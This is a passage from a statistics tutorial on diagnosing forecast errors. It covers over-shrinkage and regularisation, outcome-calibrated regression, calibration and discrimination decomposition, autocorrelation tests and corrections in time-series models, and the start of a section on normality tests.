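### Forecasts that really are too cautious

Some models do shrink their forecasts too much. Let g be a calibrated forecast with mean m, and suppose a model pulls it towards the mean by a factor k:

f = m + k(g − m).

Given f, the outcome averages m + (f − m)/k, so the slope of outcome on forecast is 1/k, or 1.25 when k = 0.8. Shrinking calibrated forecasts in this way adds (1 − k)² · Var(g) to the mean squared error. If the invented forecaster is calibrated apart from its small bias, the increase would be about 7.5, from 25 to 33.

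Random forests are a well-documented case. Malhotra and Karanicolas (2020), in *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions*, trained them on seven public datasets and found slopes of outcome on prediction above 1. In a dataset on airfoil noise, sound levels ranged from 104 to 140 decibels, but the forest's predictions ranged only from 110 to 132. A calibrated model's predictions would also vary less than the outcomes, so the narrow range alone is weak evidence of bias. For a stronger test, the researchers fitted a straight line to the forest's predictions on its own training data and used it to stretch the predictions on test data. Stretching calibrated predictions would have raised the expected squared error. Instead, the mean squared error fell from 14.2 to 8.5 for airfoil noise, from 11.2 to 8.9 for concrete strength, and from 0.560 to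 0.435 for bike rentals. For the other four datasets the gain was small or too small to see.

To find the cause, Malhotra and Karanicolas removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated data without noise. The slope persisted when the trees split the data at random, and when every tree was trained on all the cases. The remaining candidate was the last step of a decision tree, which sorts the training cases into small end groups and predicts the average outcome in each. A group that contains an extreme case usually contains milder ones too, so its average lies closer to the overall mean than the extreme case does. When the trees grew until each end group held a single case, the slope disappeared on the training data but returned on new data. Boosted trees showed no such slope in the same simulations. In boosting, each new tree is fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, so it can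 remove a slope that they left.

Over-shrinkage may also be a side effect of making a model more accurate. Coefficients estimated from limited data contain noise, which makes forecasts too variable and pushes the slope of outcome on forecast below 1. Regularisation is any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large coefficients. It reduces the noise but can push the slope above 1.

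Frank, Gao and Yang (2025) studied this trade-off in *Behavioral Machine Learning?* with almost 100,000 forecasts of companies' annual earnings per share. Unlike in the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, they regressed the error on the forecast revision, which is how much the forecast for a given year's earnings has changed since the previous year. The revision is known at forecast time, so an ideal forecast would give a coefficient of zero. A positive coefficient means that the forecasts moved too little.

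The researchers varied a boosted model's learning rate, which sets how much each new tree can change the forecast. A low rate means strong regularisation.

| Learning rate | Coefficient on the revision | Mean squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.675 | 2.242 |
| 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.901 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.907 |
| 0.3 | −0.012 | 0.923 |
| 0.4 | −0.040 | 0.946 |

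The most accurate version, with a learning rate of 0.1, clearly fails the test, with a t-statistic of 6.4. At a rate of 0.3, the coefficient is no longer significant, but the forecasts are slightly less accurate. Human analysts had a coefficient of 0.114 and a mean squared error of 0.959 on the same companies. Frank and colleagues argue that such patterns, which economists have usually attributed to psychology, may come from sensible statistical practice.

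They conclude that forecasters must in effect choose between passing the test and minimising error. In principle, a forecaster could do both by keeping the learning rate at 0.1 and adding 0.058 times the revision to each forecast, but this would lower the mean squared error by only about 0.003, from 0.901 to 0.898. Even that gain may not be achievable, because the regression includes separate effects for each company and year that nobody could have known in advance.

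Regularisation also can't explain all of the study's results. For forecasts two years ahead, the coefficients of all three machine learning methods were strongly negative, between −0.23 and −0.61, which means the forecasts moved too much. Frank and colleagues attribute this to the models responding to short-lived noise in the data as if it were news about the company.

### When predictions must be right at each true value

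People who use a forecast know the forecast but not yet the outcome, so they need it to be calibrated. Brain-age researchers, by contrast, train a model to estimate people's ages from brain scans even though they already know the ages. They study the gap between estimated and actual age because a 50-year-old whose brain looks 60 may be ageing unusually fast.

Regression to the mean distorts this gap. On average, the model overestimates young people's ages and underestimates old people's. A gap of zero is therefore a worse sign in an 80-year-old than in a 30-year-old, and comparing patients with healthy people can be misleading if the two groups differ in age. Researchers who use the gap this way have good reason to want predictions that are unbiased at each true age.

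In *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, Lee and Chen (2024) compared four standard methods on simulated data. In the linear setting, the slope of prediction on outcome in the test data fell short of 1 by 0.39 for kernel ridge regression, 0.56 for lasso, 0.68 for XGBoost and 0.75 for a random forest. Part of each shortfall is the unavoidable 1 − R², so these figures alone do not show how much better the models could have been. Lee and Chen then split the training cases into those above and those below the mean outcome, and forced the average prediction in each group to match the group's mean outcome. For kernel ridge regression, this cut the shortfall to 0.12 but raised the root mean squared error from 0.54 to 0.64. For lasso, it cut the shortfall to 0.08 but raised the error from 0.56 to 0.68.

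Their later method, outcome-calibrated regression, builds the requirement into least squares. It chooses the coefficients with the smallest squared error among those that satisfy two constraints on the training data:

Cov(f, y) = Var(y), and the mean of f equals the mean of y.

The first constraint makes the slope of prediction on outcome equal to 1, and the second then makes the intercept zero. In a regression with an intercept, the solution stretches the ordinary least-squares predictions away from the mean by a factor of 1/R², which also multiplies the mean squared error by 1/R².

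The simulations in Lee and Chen's 2026 paper closely match this formula. Each of these results is an average over 500 simulated training sets of 500 cases:

| Predictors | Standard deviation of noise | R² of least squares | Mean squared error, least squares | Mean squared error, outcome-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.79 |
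| 2 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 3.01 |

The increase in squared error is modest when the outcome is easy to predict and very large when it isn't. The outcomes in the last row have a variance of 1.5, so always predicting the mean would have half the squared error of the outcome-calibrated predictions. The formula implies that this method has a larger squared error than a constant prediction whenever R² is below one half. The constraint also fixes only a straight-line slope, so predictions can still be biased at some true values if the relationship is curved.

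Lee and Chen give a second argument for accepting this drawback. Researchers sometimes use a predicted outcome in place of the real one when studying how the outcome relates to another variable, W. If W is related to the prediction only through the true outcome, regressing least-squares predictions on W gives R² times the true coefficient. Outcome-calibrated predictions should give the full coefficient.

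The simulation accompanying this argument supports it only weakly. The true coefficient was 0.5, and the outcome-calibrated estimates averaged between 0.26 and 0.66 across eight settings, but their standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 3.3, far too large for a single study's estimate to be informative. The least-squares estimates were close to zero, about what predictors unrelated to the outcome would produce. Brain scans contain information about age, so the method may work much better on them.

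The constraint would be a mistake for ordinary forecasting. It would stretch the invented forecaster's forecasts by about 13% and raise the mean squared error from 25 to about 28. The errors would no longer be correlated with the outcome, but the slope of outcome on forecast would fall to 0.88, so scores forecast to be 20 points above average would turn out to be only about 18 points above it on average.

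### Calibrated but uninformative

Gneiting and Resin split the mean squared error into parts that separate calibration from information. Let r = E[y | f] be the recalibrated forecast, the average outcome after each forecast value, and let μ be the mean outcome. Then

mean squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty,

where

- miscalibration is the average of (f − r)²,
- discrimination is the average of (r − μ)²,
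- uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes.

Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration would lower the error. It can be split into the squared mean bias and a remainder due to bias that varies with the forecast. Discrimination measures how much the average outcome varies across forecast values, so it is large when the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which is the same for every forecaster. Subtracting miscalibration from discrimination and dividing the result by uncertainty gives 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the outcomes. This is the usual R² when the model is a least-squares regression evaluated on its training data.

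The simulated outcomes of Lerch and colleagues show how the parts behave. This example adds two forecasters to the original three. One halves the signal, as an over-regularised model might, and the other triples it, as outcome-calibrated regression would. The values are calculated from the formulas, and the uncertainty is 1 for every forecaster.

| Forecast | Slope of outcome on forecast | Slope of error on outcome | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Mean squared error |
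|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Half the signal | 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Three times the signal | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| The signal plus 2.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 6.25 | 0.33 | 6.92 |
| Always 0 | Undefined | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The four forecasters that use the signal have the same discrimination, because rescaling or adding a constant turns one set of forecasts into another. They differ only in miscalibration. The forecaster with no slope in the error-against-outcome plot has three times the squared error of the one that forecasts the signal itself.

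With real data, the analyst has to estimate the recalibrated forecasts, for example with the pool-adjacent-violators method. Estimated miscalibration is never negative, so even a calibrated forecaster will appear slightly miscalibrated in a finite record. In the earlier four-case example, estimated miscalibration is 29.5 out of a mean squared error of 31.5, mostly because the method can fit four points almost perfectly.

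Gneiting and Resin apply the decomposition to two models of butterfly population size, a ridge regression and a simple null model. Both are reliable, but the ridge regression has more discrimination, so its mean squared error is lower (0.224 against 0.262). They also examine the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, using versions of the decomposition for probabilities and quantiles. Miscalibration generally grows and discrimination shrinks at longer horizons. From four quarters ahead, the forecasts do worse than a constant, although that constant is calculated from the outcomes, so nobody could have known it in advance.

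A constant forecast equal to the mean outcome is perfectly calibrated, because outcomes average to the only value it gives. Its mean error is zero, and a plot of its errors against the forecasts is a single vertical line of points centred on zero. Tichy notes that a forecaster could also pass the check for mean bias by shuffling good forecasts at random among the items in a shop. The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression would detect the shuffling, because the slope would be close to zero instead of one. It can't detect the constant forecast, because a regression needs forecasts that vary. Measuring discrimination does detect it, because a constant forecast has a discrimination of zero.

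## Autocorrelation: do errors persist over time?

Autocorrelation depends on the order of the days, unlike the checks so far. Shuffling the invented forecaster's 400 days would not change the mean error, the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope or the estimated discrimination. If today's error helps to predict tomorrow's, a model that forecasts one day ahead does not fully use the information already available.

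### From a correlation to a test

The autocorrelation at lag k compares each error with the one k steps earlier:

r_k = Σ (e_t − ē)(e_{t−k} − ē) / Σ (e_t − ē)².

The upper sum runs over the n − k pairs of errors that lie k steps apart, and the lower sum over all n errors. The values r_k make up the autocorrelation function, which analysts usually plot as a row of bars. If the errors are independent, each r_k has a standard error of about 1/√n. For 400 days this is 0.05, so values between −0.1 and +0.1 are unremarkable. The invented forecaster's r₁ of 0.3 is six standard errors from zero. If the errors are independent, an average of about one bar in a plot of twenty lags will fall outside the ±0.1 limits by chance, so a single bar slightly beyond them at lag 13 is weak evidence of autocorrelation.

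The Durbin-Watson statistic looks at lag one only:

d = Σ (e_t − e_{t−1})² / Σ e_t² ≈ 2(1 − r₁).

The Durbin-Watson statistic d lies between 0 and 4, and 2 means no correlation. Persistent errors change little from one day to the next, which makes d small. The invented forecaster has a d of about 1.4. Durbin and Watson designed the statistic for regression residuals, which average zero. Held-out errors can be biased, and a bias lowers d by inflating its denominator. For example, independent errors with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5 give a d of about 1, the same as unbiased errors with an r₁ of 0.5. Subtracting the mean error before computing d avoids this.

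The Ljung-Box statistic combines the first m lags:

Q = n(n + 2) · [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_m²/(n − m)].

For independent errors, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. With m = 1, the invented forecaster's Q is 400 × 402 × 0.09/399, or about 36, above the 5% threshold of 3.84. A larger m can detect patterns at longer lags, but it makes a weak correlation at lag one harder to detect. An r₁ of 0.12 over 400 days gives a Q of 5.8, which is significant with m = 1. Adding nine lags with no true autocorrelation raises Q to about 15, which is below the new threshold of 18.3.

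In the Breusch-Godfrey test, the analyst regresses each error on the model's inputs and the previous p errors, then multiplies the regression's R² by n. If the earlier errors have no predictive value, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. For the invented forecaster, the previous error alone gives an R² of 0.09 and a statistic of 36 again. The test checks for autocorrelation at all lags up to p and, unlike Durbin-Watson, remains valid when the model's inputs include past outcomes.

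The choice of test can change the conclusion. In *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*, Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a linear regression to forecast the volatility of five American stocks and funds one hourly price bar ahead. The errors had an average autocorrelation of −0.02 at lag one and −0.37 at lag six. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which tests only lag one, would be about 2.05, which would suggest no autocorrelation. With around 1,860 test errors per asset, a Ljung-Box statistic over six lags would be about 250, far above the threshold of 12.6.

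### Fewer independent errors than days

Correlated errors partly repeat one another, so 400 of them contain less information about the bias than 400 independent ones. Over a long record, the variance of the mean error is

Var(ē) = (s²/n) · (1 + 2r₁ + 2r₂ + 2r₃ + …).

In the simplest pattern, called a first-order autoregression, each error equals ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise. The autocorrelation at lag k is then ρᵏ, the bracket adds up to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), and the record is worth

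n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent errors. For the invented forecaster this effective sample size is 400 × 0.7/1.3, or about 215. The standard error of its mean error rises from 0.25 to 0.34, and the t-value for bias falls from 1.6 to about 1.2. An unbiased forecaster would produce a t at least that far from zero about 24% of the time. The record still supports the claim that the bias is smaller than one point, but only just, because the deciding t-value is now −1.8 instead of −2.4 and the limit is −1.65.

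The effective sample size depends on the autocorrelation at all lags, not just the first. Suppose a third of the error variance comes from a slow influence with a day-to-day correlation of 0.9, and the rest is independent noise. The lag-one autocorrelation is again 0.3, but the values at lags two to four are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.22, compared with 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01 for the autoregression. The bracket now adds up to 7, so the 400 days are equivalent to only 57 independent ones, and t falls to 0.6. This is why it helps to look at the whole autocorrelation function before correcting a standard error.

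A common alternative, the Newey-West estimator, makes no assumption about the pattern. It uses the estimated autocorrelations up to a chosen lag L and gives the longer lags less weight:

Var(ē) = (s²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/(L + 1)) r_k], with k running from 1 to L.

If the invented forecaster's errors follow the autoregression, L = 5 gives a standard error of 0.32, slightly below the correct 0.34. For the slower pattern, the same L would give only about 0.38, when the correct standard error is 0.66. L therefore has to be long enough to cover the lags over which the errors remain correlated.

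The adjustment can be very large in data sampled every few minutes. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023) modelled French electricity demand from temperature and the calendar. It trained the model on data for 2014 to 2017 and examined the errors over the next two years (35,040 half-hours). The errors had a standard deviation of 1.6 gigawatts (GW) and a mean of −0.14 GW, so the forecasts were slightly too high on average. A t-test gave a 95% interval for the mean of −0.16 to −0.12 GW and a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

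That interval assumes that the half-hourly errors are independent, but the same study found autocorrelations well above zero that faded slowly. If, for illustration, the errors follow a first-order autoregression with a correlation of 0.95 from one half-hour to the next, the 35,040 errors are equivalent to about 900 independent ones. The interval then runs from −0.24 to −0.04 GW, six times as wide as before. The bias is still significant, with a t-value of −2.6, but the evidence is no longer overwhelming. At a correlation of about 0.97, the interval reaches zero. Such a correlation would imply one of about a quarter between errors at the same time on successive days, which is quite possible for a model that doesn't use the previous day's demand.

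Doumèche and colleagues also ran a Ljung-Box test over one day of lags. It decisively rejected the hypothesis that the errors were uncorrelated, which they took as confirmation that the errors were not stationary. A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. A stationary series can still be autocorrelated, so the Ljung-Box test can't show that the errors aren't stationary. For example, the autoregression with a correlation of 0.95 is stationary, but its autocorrelations fade slowly and it would fail the test just as badly. To show that the errors aren't stationary, an analyst could compare their mean across many separate months, using standard errors that allow for the correlation, or run a test designed for the purpose, such as the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that the series is stationary. The study's broader conclusion, that something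 besides temperature and the calendar affects demand, depends only on the errors being autocorrelated.

### Where persistence comes from

The most common cause of autocorrelated errors is a persistent influence missing from the model's inputs. Doumèche and colleagues left past demand and the long-term trend out of the French model to see what temperature and the calendar could explain by themselves. They also compared related models with different inputs, both in a normal period and in the winter of 2022–2023, when France cut its electricity use during the energy crisis. The work index in the table uses mobile-phone data to estimate how many people are at work.

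| Inputs | Root mean squared error, normal period (GW) | Same, winter 2022–2023 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 3.53 | 6.13 |
| Temperature and calendar | 1.33 | 5.60 |
| Temperature, calendar and work index | 1.09 | 5.24 |
| Temperature, calendar and past demand | 0.89 | 2.61 |
| All of these | 0.80 | 2.60 |

Adding demand from the previous day and the previous week to the model's inputs cut the error by a third in the normal period and by more than half in the crisis winter. Past demand helps because it reflects other influences on electricity use. If people used less electricity than expected yesterday, they will probably do so again today, and the model can lower its forecast without data on the cause.

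Slow drift is another cause. In that winter, demand averaged 10.6% less than the model trained on 2014 to 2017 had forecast. A shift like this produces a long run of errors with the same sign. If forecasts are three points too low for the first half of a record and three points too high for the second, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of four points, the autocorrelation is about 0.36 at lag one and hardly lower at lag ten. Bars that barely shrink from one lag to the next therefore suggest a shift in the bias, and a fade within a few lags suggests a shorter-lived cause.

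A model can also have the right inputs and give recent values the wrong weight. Suppose the outcome, measured from its average, follows

y_t = 0.8·y_{t−1} + v_t,

where v_t is unpredictable, and the model forecasts b·y_{t−1}. Its error is (0.8 − b)·y_{t−1} + v_t. With b = 0.5 the model reacts too little to yesterday's value, and r₁ is 0.4. With b = 1 it forecasts that nothing will change, which is an overreaction because outcomes tend to drift back towards the average, and r₁ is −0.1. In this setting a positive correlation points to underreaction and a negative one to a mild overreaction.

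The invented forecaster's r₁ of 0.3 could come from a missing input, a drifting bias or underreaction. Autocorrelations at longer lags and a plot of the errors over time would help to tell these apart. A spike at lag seven would suggest that the model handles the difference between weekdays and weekends badly.

### Correlated errors without a fault

Even an optimal h-step forecast can have strongly correlated errors up to h − 1 steps apart. If an outcome changes by an independent random amount each day, the best forecast is always the latest value, and the error of a five-day forecast is the sum of five daily changes. Forecasts issued on successive days share four of those changes, so r₁ is 0.8 and the Durbin-Watson statistic is 0.4. For an h-step forecast of this outcome, the autocorrelation at lag k is (h − k)/h, and n overlapping errors provide about as much information as n/h independent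 ones, so 400 five-day forecasts are equivalent to about 80 independent ones.

To test such forecasts, an analyst can keep only every fifth one, or examine only lags five and beyond. In the second case, the usual limits of ±0.1 should here be about 1.8 times as wide, because the correlation at short lags makes the estimates at longer lags noisier. Overlap also affects comparisons between models. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of the next 96 steps, issued at every step, and used a Newey-West estimate with 96 lags to judge whether differences in accuracy were significant.

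Training residuals cause the opposite problem, because fitting can hide correlation. Suppose each outcome is half the previous one plus noise, and the noise has an autocorrelation of 0.5. A least-squares regression of today's outcome on yesterday's then gives a coefficient of about 0.8 instead of 0.5, because yesterday's outcome contains yesterday's noise, which is correlated with today's. The residuals have an autocorrelation of only 0.2 and a Durbin-Watson statistic of 1.6, whereas the noise itself would give 0.5 and 1.0. The usual thresholds are also too wide. If the noise is independent and the true coefficient is φ, the standard error of r₁ is about φ/√n instead of 1/√n, so a test that assumes 1/√n will miss real correlation. The Breusch-Godfrey test solves both problems by including the model's inputs in its regression.

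For classical time-series models, the Ljung-Box test is corrected by subtracting the number of fitted autoregressive and moving-average coefficients from the degrees of freedom. Neural networks have no equivalent rule. Subtracting the parameter count is impossible when a network has five million parameters and the test has twenty lags, and nobody knows what the right number would be. Held-out errors largely avoid this problem because no parameter has been adjusted to make them small. A test with m lags then has m degrees of freedom, at least when the training set is much larger than the test set.

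Autocorrelation has no meaning when the cases are in an arbitrary order, as test images, patients and exam questions usually are. Rearranging the rows changes every r_k, and an unlucky order can produce a significant result for a model without faults. Some statistical software still prints a Durbin-Watson value with every regression. A calibrated forecaster's errors tend to rise with the outcome, so sorting the cases by outcome puts similar errors next to each other and gives an r₁ of about 1 − R². For the invented forecaster, whose R² is 0.88, sorting 400 cases this way gives an r₁ of about 0.12, which is enough for the Ljung-Box test at lag one to reject. If the rows do have a structure, such as several patients from each hospital, comparing errors within and between hospitals is more informative. If a file contains several time series one after another, the analyst should compute the autocorrelations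 within each series.

### Tests on recent forecasters

Biswas, Elahi and colleagues (2026), in *One Step Closer to Ground Truth*, ran Ljung-Box tests on the forecast errors of a transformer neural network on eight public datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. The p-value was below one in a million on every dataset at 7, 10, 20 and 30 lags. They concluded that the errors contain patterns a second model could learn.

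The design made rejection almost certain. The transformer forecast at least 96 steps ahead from every point in the series, so each time step received many forecasts, which the researchers averaged before computing the errors. These errors would be strongly correlated over time even for an ideal model. They also came from the training data, and the series were long. With 5,000 observations, a lag-one autocorrelation of just 0.07 gives a p-value below one in a million.

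Kim and colleagues ran a much cleaner test on five datasets of the same kind. They used DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, and tested its one-step-ahead errors on data not used in training. Overlap can't explain correlation in one-step errors. The Ljung-Box test with 24 lags rejected independence on every dataset in each of five runs, with a largest p-value of 0.008. But the autocorrelation was strong only on the weather data. On the other four datasets, the test rejected independence mostly because the records were long enough for it to detect small correlations.

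They then checked whether the forecaster's inputs could predict its errors. A regression used summary statistics of each input window, such as its trend and seasonal pattern, to predict the average error over the whole forecast horizon. Its cross-validated R² was negative on all five datasets, between −0.15 and −0.82, so it did worse than a constant prediction equal to the mean of these errors. An error can be correlated with the previous one even if a summary of the inputs doesn't predict it.

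*MORA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied nine forecasters on eight datasets. It treated the errors over each forecast horizon as a curve and split that curve into cosine waves, from slowest to fastest. On the weather dataset, the slowest twelfth of the waves contained about 80% of the squared error for each of three forecasters. If the errors were independent, that share would be only about 8%. Most of the error therefore came from getting the general level or slow movement of the series wrong, rather than from rapid fluctuations.

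However, slow errors within one forecast aren't necessarily a fault. If the outcome moves by an independent random amount at each step, every unexpected movement shifts all later values, so even the best possible forecast's errors build up along the horizon. The slowest eight of 96 waves would then contain about 97% of the squared error. The 80% figure describes the kind of error that remained but doesn't show that a better forecaster would have avoided it.

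Li and colleagues then fitted a simple linear model that predicted the average error over the horizon from the eight slowest waves in the input history, and sorted the test cases by its predictions. Groups with higher predicted errors generally had higher actual errors, so part of the error was predictable from data that the forecasters had already received. Kim and colleagues summarized the inputs differently, which may explain the negative R² in their test. They also gave their forecaster 384 past steps instead of 96, which may have left less predictable error for a second model to find.

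### Using the last error to improve the next forecast

In principle, correlated errors are easy to exploit. If errors follow a first-order autoregression, adding ρ times the latest error to the next forecast multiplies the error variance by 1 − ρ². For the invented forecaster, adding 0.3 times yesterday's error would lower the variance from 25 to about 22.8, a gain of only 9%, even though every test easily detects the correlation. The gain also depends on knowing yesterday's outcome in time. If outcomes arrive a day late, the best available correlation is 0.3², or 0.09, and the gain is less than 1%.

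Like a correction for bias, a correction for autocorrelation helps only if the pattern lasts. Adding 0.3 times the previous error to each forecast makes the forecasts worse once the true correlation between successive errors falls below 0.15.

Statisticians have made this kind of adjustment to linear regressions since the 1940s, and later work extended it to neural networks. Sun, Lang and Boning (2021), in *Adjusting for Autocorrelated Errors in Neural Networks for Time Series*, assumed that each error is ρ times the previous one plus independent noise. The model then becomes

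y_t = f(x_t) + ρ·(y_{t−1} − f(x_{t−1})) + noise,

where f is the network and x_t its input. Training adjusts ρ together with the network's own parameters, so the network doesn't have to finish learning before the correction begins. They reported better accuracy in almost all their comparisons.

More recent methods replace the single number ρ with a second model. Biswas and colleagues trained another transformer to predict the first one's errors and added 5% of each predicted error to the forecast. They reported very large gains, such as a fall in mean squared error from 0.148 to 0.017 on electricity use 96 steps ahead. The correction as they describe it can hardly account for this, because even if the second transformer predicted every error perfectly, 95% of each error would remain and the squared error would fall by only about 10%. The reported fall is 89%, so something else in the procedure,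 such as the rescaling of forecasts before scoring, probably produced most of it.

One of their control experiments also suggests that the second transformer learned little from the order of the errors. They trained it on the same errors in shuffled order, which destroys any connection between one error and the next. On one set of electricity transformer readings, its mean squared error 96 steps ahead was 10.4 with shuffling and 9.8 without. On another set, its mean squared error was lower with shuffling (24.6 against 29.6). Autocorrelation that fades within a few steps is of little use in predicting errors 96 steps later.

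Li and colleagues correct forecasts without using past errors. Their method estimates the average outcome in each segment of the forecast horizon, partly by extending the current level and recurring patterns and partly by regression on the input history. It then moves the forecast's average in each segment towards the estimate, by less where the estimates have been unreliable. The researchers fitted the correction on training and validation data and scored it on later data. Across six forecasters, twelve datasets and four horizons, it lowered the mean squared error in 96.2% of 288 cases. The average reduction was 7.2% on the datasets with long horizons and 28.1% on those with short ones.

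They also corrected three foundation models, which are large forecasters trained in advance on many time series and used on new data without further training. The results below are for electricity transformer readings taken every 15 minutes, averaged over four horizons. A history of 96 readings covers one day, and 512 readings cover more than five days.

| Model | Mean squared error with 96 past readings | After correction | Mean squared error with 512 past readings | After correction |
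|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.616 | 0.366 | 0.387 | 0.338 |
| Sundial | 0.537 | 0.369 | 0.366 | 0.338 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.875 | 0.370 | 0.381 | 0.341 |

With one day of history, the correction removes between 31% and 58% of the squared error. Giving the models a longer history without the correction reduces the error nearly as much for Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, and slightly more for Sundial, so much of the predictable error came from showing the models only one day. With the longer history, the correction's average gain over all eight datasets falls from 22% to 6% for Chronos-2 and from 29% to 9% for TimesFM 2.5. Part of the remaining gain may come from the correction's use of each dataset's training data, which the foundation models were not fitted to.

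Kim and colleagues were more concerned that a correction can make forecasts worse. A correction fitted on held-out data lowered DLinear's squared error by 7.5% on one dataset and raised it by 5.2% on another. With a different forecaster, a correction that kept learning from new errors raised the squared error on exchange rates by 65%. The errors were hard to use because the full outcome of a 96-step forecast is known only 96 steps later.

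Their solution averages the original forecast with two corrected versions, using weights that depend on past performance. After each completed forecast, the method multiplies each version's weight by exp(−η · loss), where η is a small constant and the loss is that version's scaled squared error. It then rescales the weights to sum to one, so a version with large errors soon loses influence. On exchange rates, the combination was still 5.8% worse than the original forecast when it started with equal weights on the original and the learning correction, because no losses were available for the first 96 steps. Setting the starting weights by running the same procedure on earlier held-out data removed this problem.

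Over 28 combinations of dataset and forecaster, the weighted average of the three versions was never more than 0.15% worse than the original forecast, and at best it was 11.5% better. It also lowered the mean squared error of the day-ahead demand forecasts that European grid operators publish in all seven zones tested, by between almost nothing and 57%. Single corrections roughly doubled the error in the zone where the published forecast was already most accurate. Grid operators first publish provisional demand figures and later revise them. Corrections fitted to the provisional figures improved forecasts of the final figures in only four of the seven zones, because they were also fitted to the errors in the provisional data.

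The volatility study by Lian and colleagues is the clearest case of a failed correction. Their regression predicted the logarithm of the summed squared returns over six hourly bars, with a mean squared error of 0.305. They then trained a recurrent neural network on the regression's training residuals. Adding its predictions to the forecasts raised the error to 0.359, with increases for all five assets. The same type of network applied directly to the volatility series had an error of 0.265. However, the researchers chose the settings of both networks by their results on the evaluation period, which biases both networks' errors downward.

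The regression's errors were nevertheless predictable. Their correlation at lag six was −0.37, so a linear correction using the error from six bars earlier could remove about 14% of the squared error, lowering it to about 0.26. The correction networks that Lian and colleagues selected used only the last five errors, which excluded lag six. Versions that used the last ten or twenty errors included it but performed worse, perhaps because they also had more noise to fit.

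Lian and colleagues don't settle on a cause for the correlation at lag six, but it probably comes from how they constructed the outcome. An unexpectedly large price movement raises the six-bar sum, so the forecast is too low. Six bars later, that movement drops out of the sum and volatility falls. The regression's only inputs are the current value and two averages, so it doesn't predict the fall, and its forecast is too high. Since the old price movement is known in advance, adding it to the inputs might remove much of the correlation without a second model.

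## Normality: what the shape of the error distribution does and does not show

Whether a forecaster's errors are normal does not show whether they are biased. If the errors are normal with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the forecasts are almost always too low. The errors would still pass the usual normality tests, which do not depend on where the distribution is centred. Conversely, the errors of Gneiting's statistician average zero but are strongly skewed.

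The shape of the error distribution matters when an analyst uses a normal formula for prediction intervals or tail probabilities. Suppose the outcomes follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the forecast is always 1. The normal 95% interval, 1 ± 1.96, contains 94.8% of the outcomes, but every miss is above the interval because the outcome can't be negative. The formula is much less accurate for rare events. It gives a probability of 0.13% for an error more than three standard deviations above zero, but the true probability is 1.8%, about 14 times as high.

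### Plots and summary numbers

A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot compares the sorted errors with the values expected from a normal sample. It plots the i-th smallest of n errors on the vertical axis against the standard normal quantile at probability (i − 0.5)/n on the horizontal axis. With 400 errors, the smallest is plotted against −3.02 and the largest against +3.02. If the errors are normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the points lie close to the line m + s·z, where z is the standard normal quantile. A bias moves the line up or down without bending it.

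According to a table in SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure*, both tails are long if the left end of a normal Q-Q plot falls below the line and the right end rises above it. Thin tails give the opposite pattern, which UCD's *Quantile-Quantile Plots* illustrates with a uniform distribution. Skewed errors bend both ends the same way, upwards for a long right tail and downwards for a long left one. The outermost points vary a lot by chance, so it helps to compare the plot with those of a few simulated normal samples of the same size.

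Two numbers summarize the shape:

skewness S = average of ((e − ē)/s)³,

excess kurtosis K = average of ((e − ē)/s)⁴ − 3.

Skewness and excess kurtosis are both zero for a normal distribution. Positive skewness means a longer right tail, with some forecasts far too low. Positive excess kurtosis means heavy tails, with more extreme errors than a normal distribution of the same variance would produce. For n independent normal errors, the standard errors of the sample skewness and excess kurtosis are about √(6/n) and √(24/n), or 0.12 and 0.24 for 400 days.

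Taking logarithms often reduces skewness. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, counted the tokens (short pieces of text) that seven language models wrote when editing code. The counts' skewness was between 0.73 and 7.64 for six of the models before taking logs, and between −1.09 and 0.79 for all seven afterwards. But a forecaster trained on logs no longer forecasts the mean, as in the workers' compensation example, so taking logs can bias the forecasts while making the errors look more normal.

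### Four tests of normality

The Jarque-Bera test combines the two summary numbers:

JB = (n/6) · (S² + K²/4).

For normal errors and large n, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the 5% threshold is 5.99. With 400 errors and no skewness, the test rejects normality when the excess kurtosis is above 0.6.

The Shapiro-Wilk test measures how straight the Q-Q plot is. Its statistic W is close to the squared correlation between the sorted errors and the sorted values expected from a normal sample. The test rejects normality when W is too far below 1.

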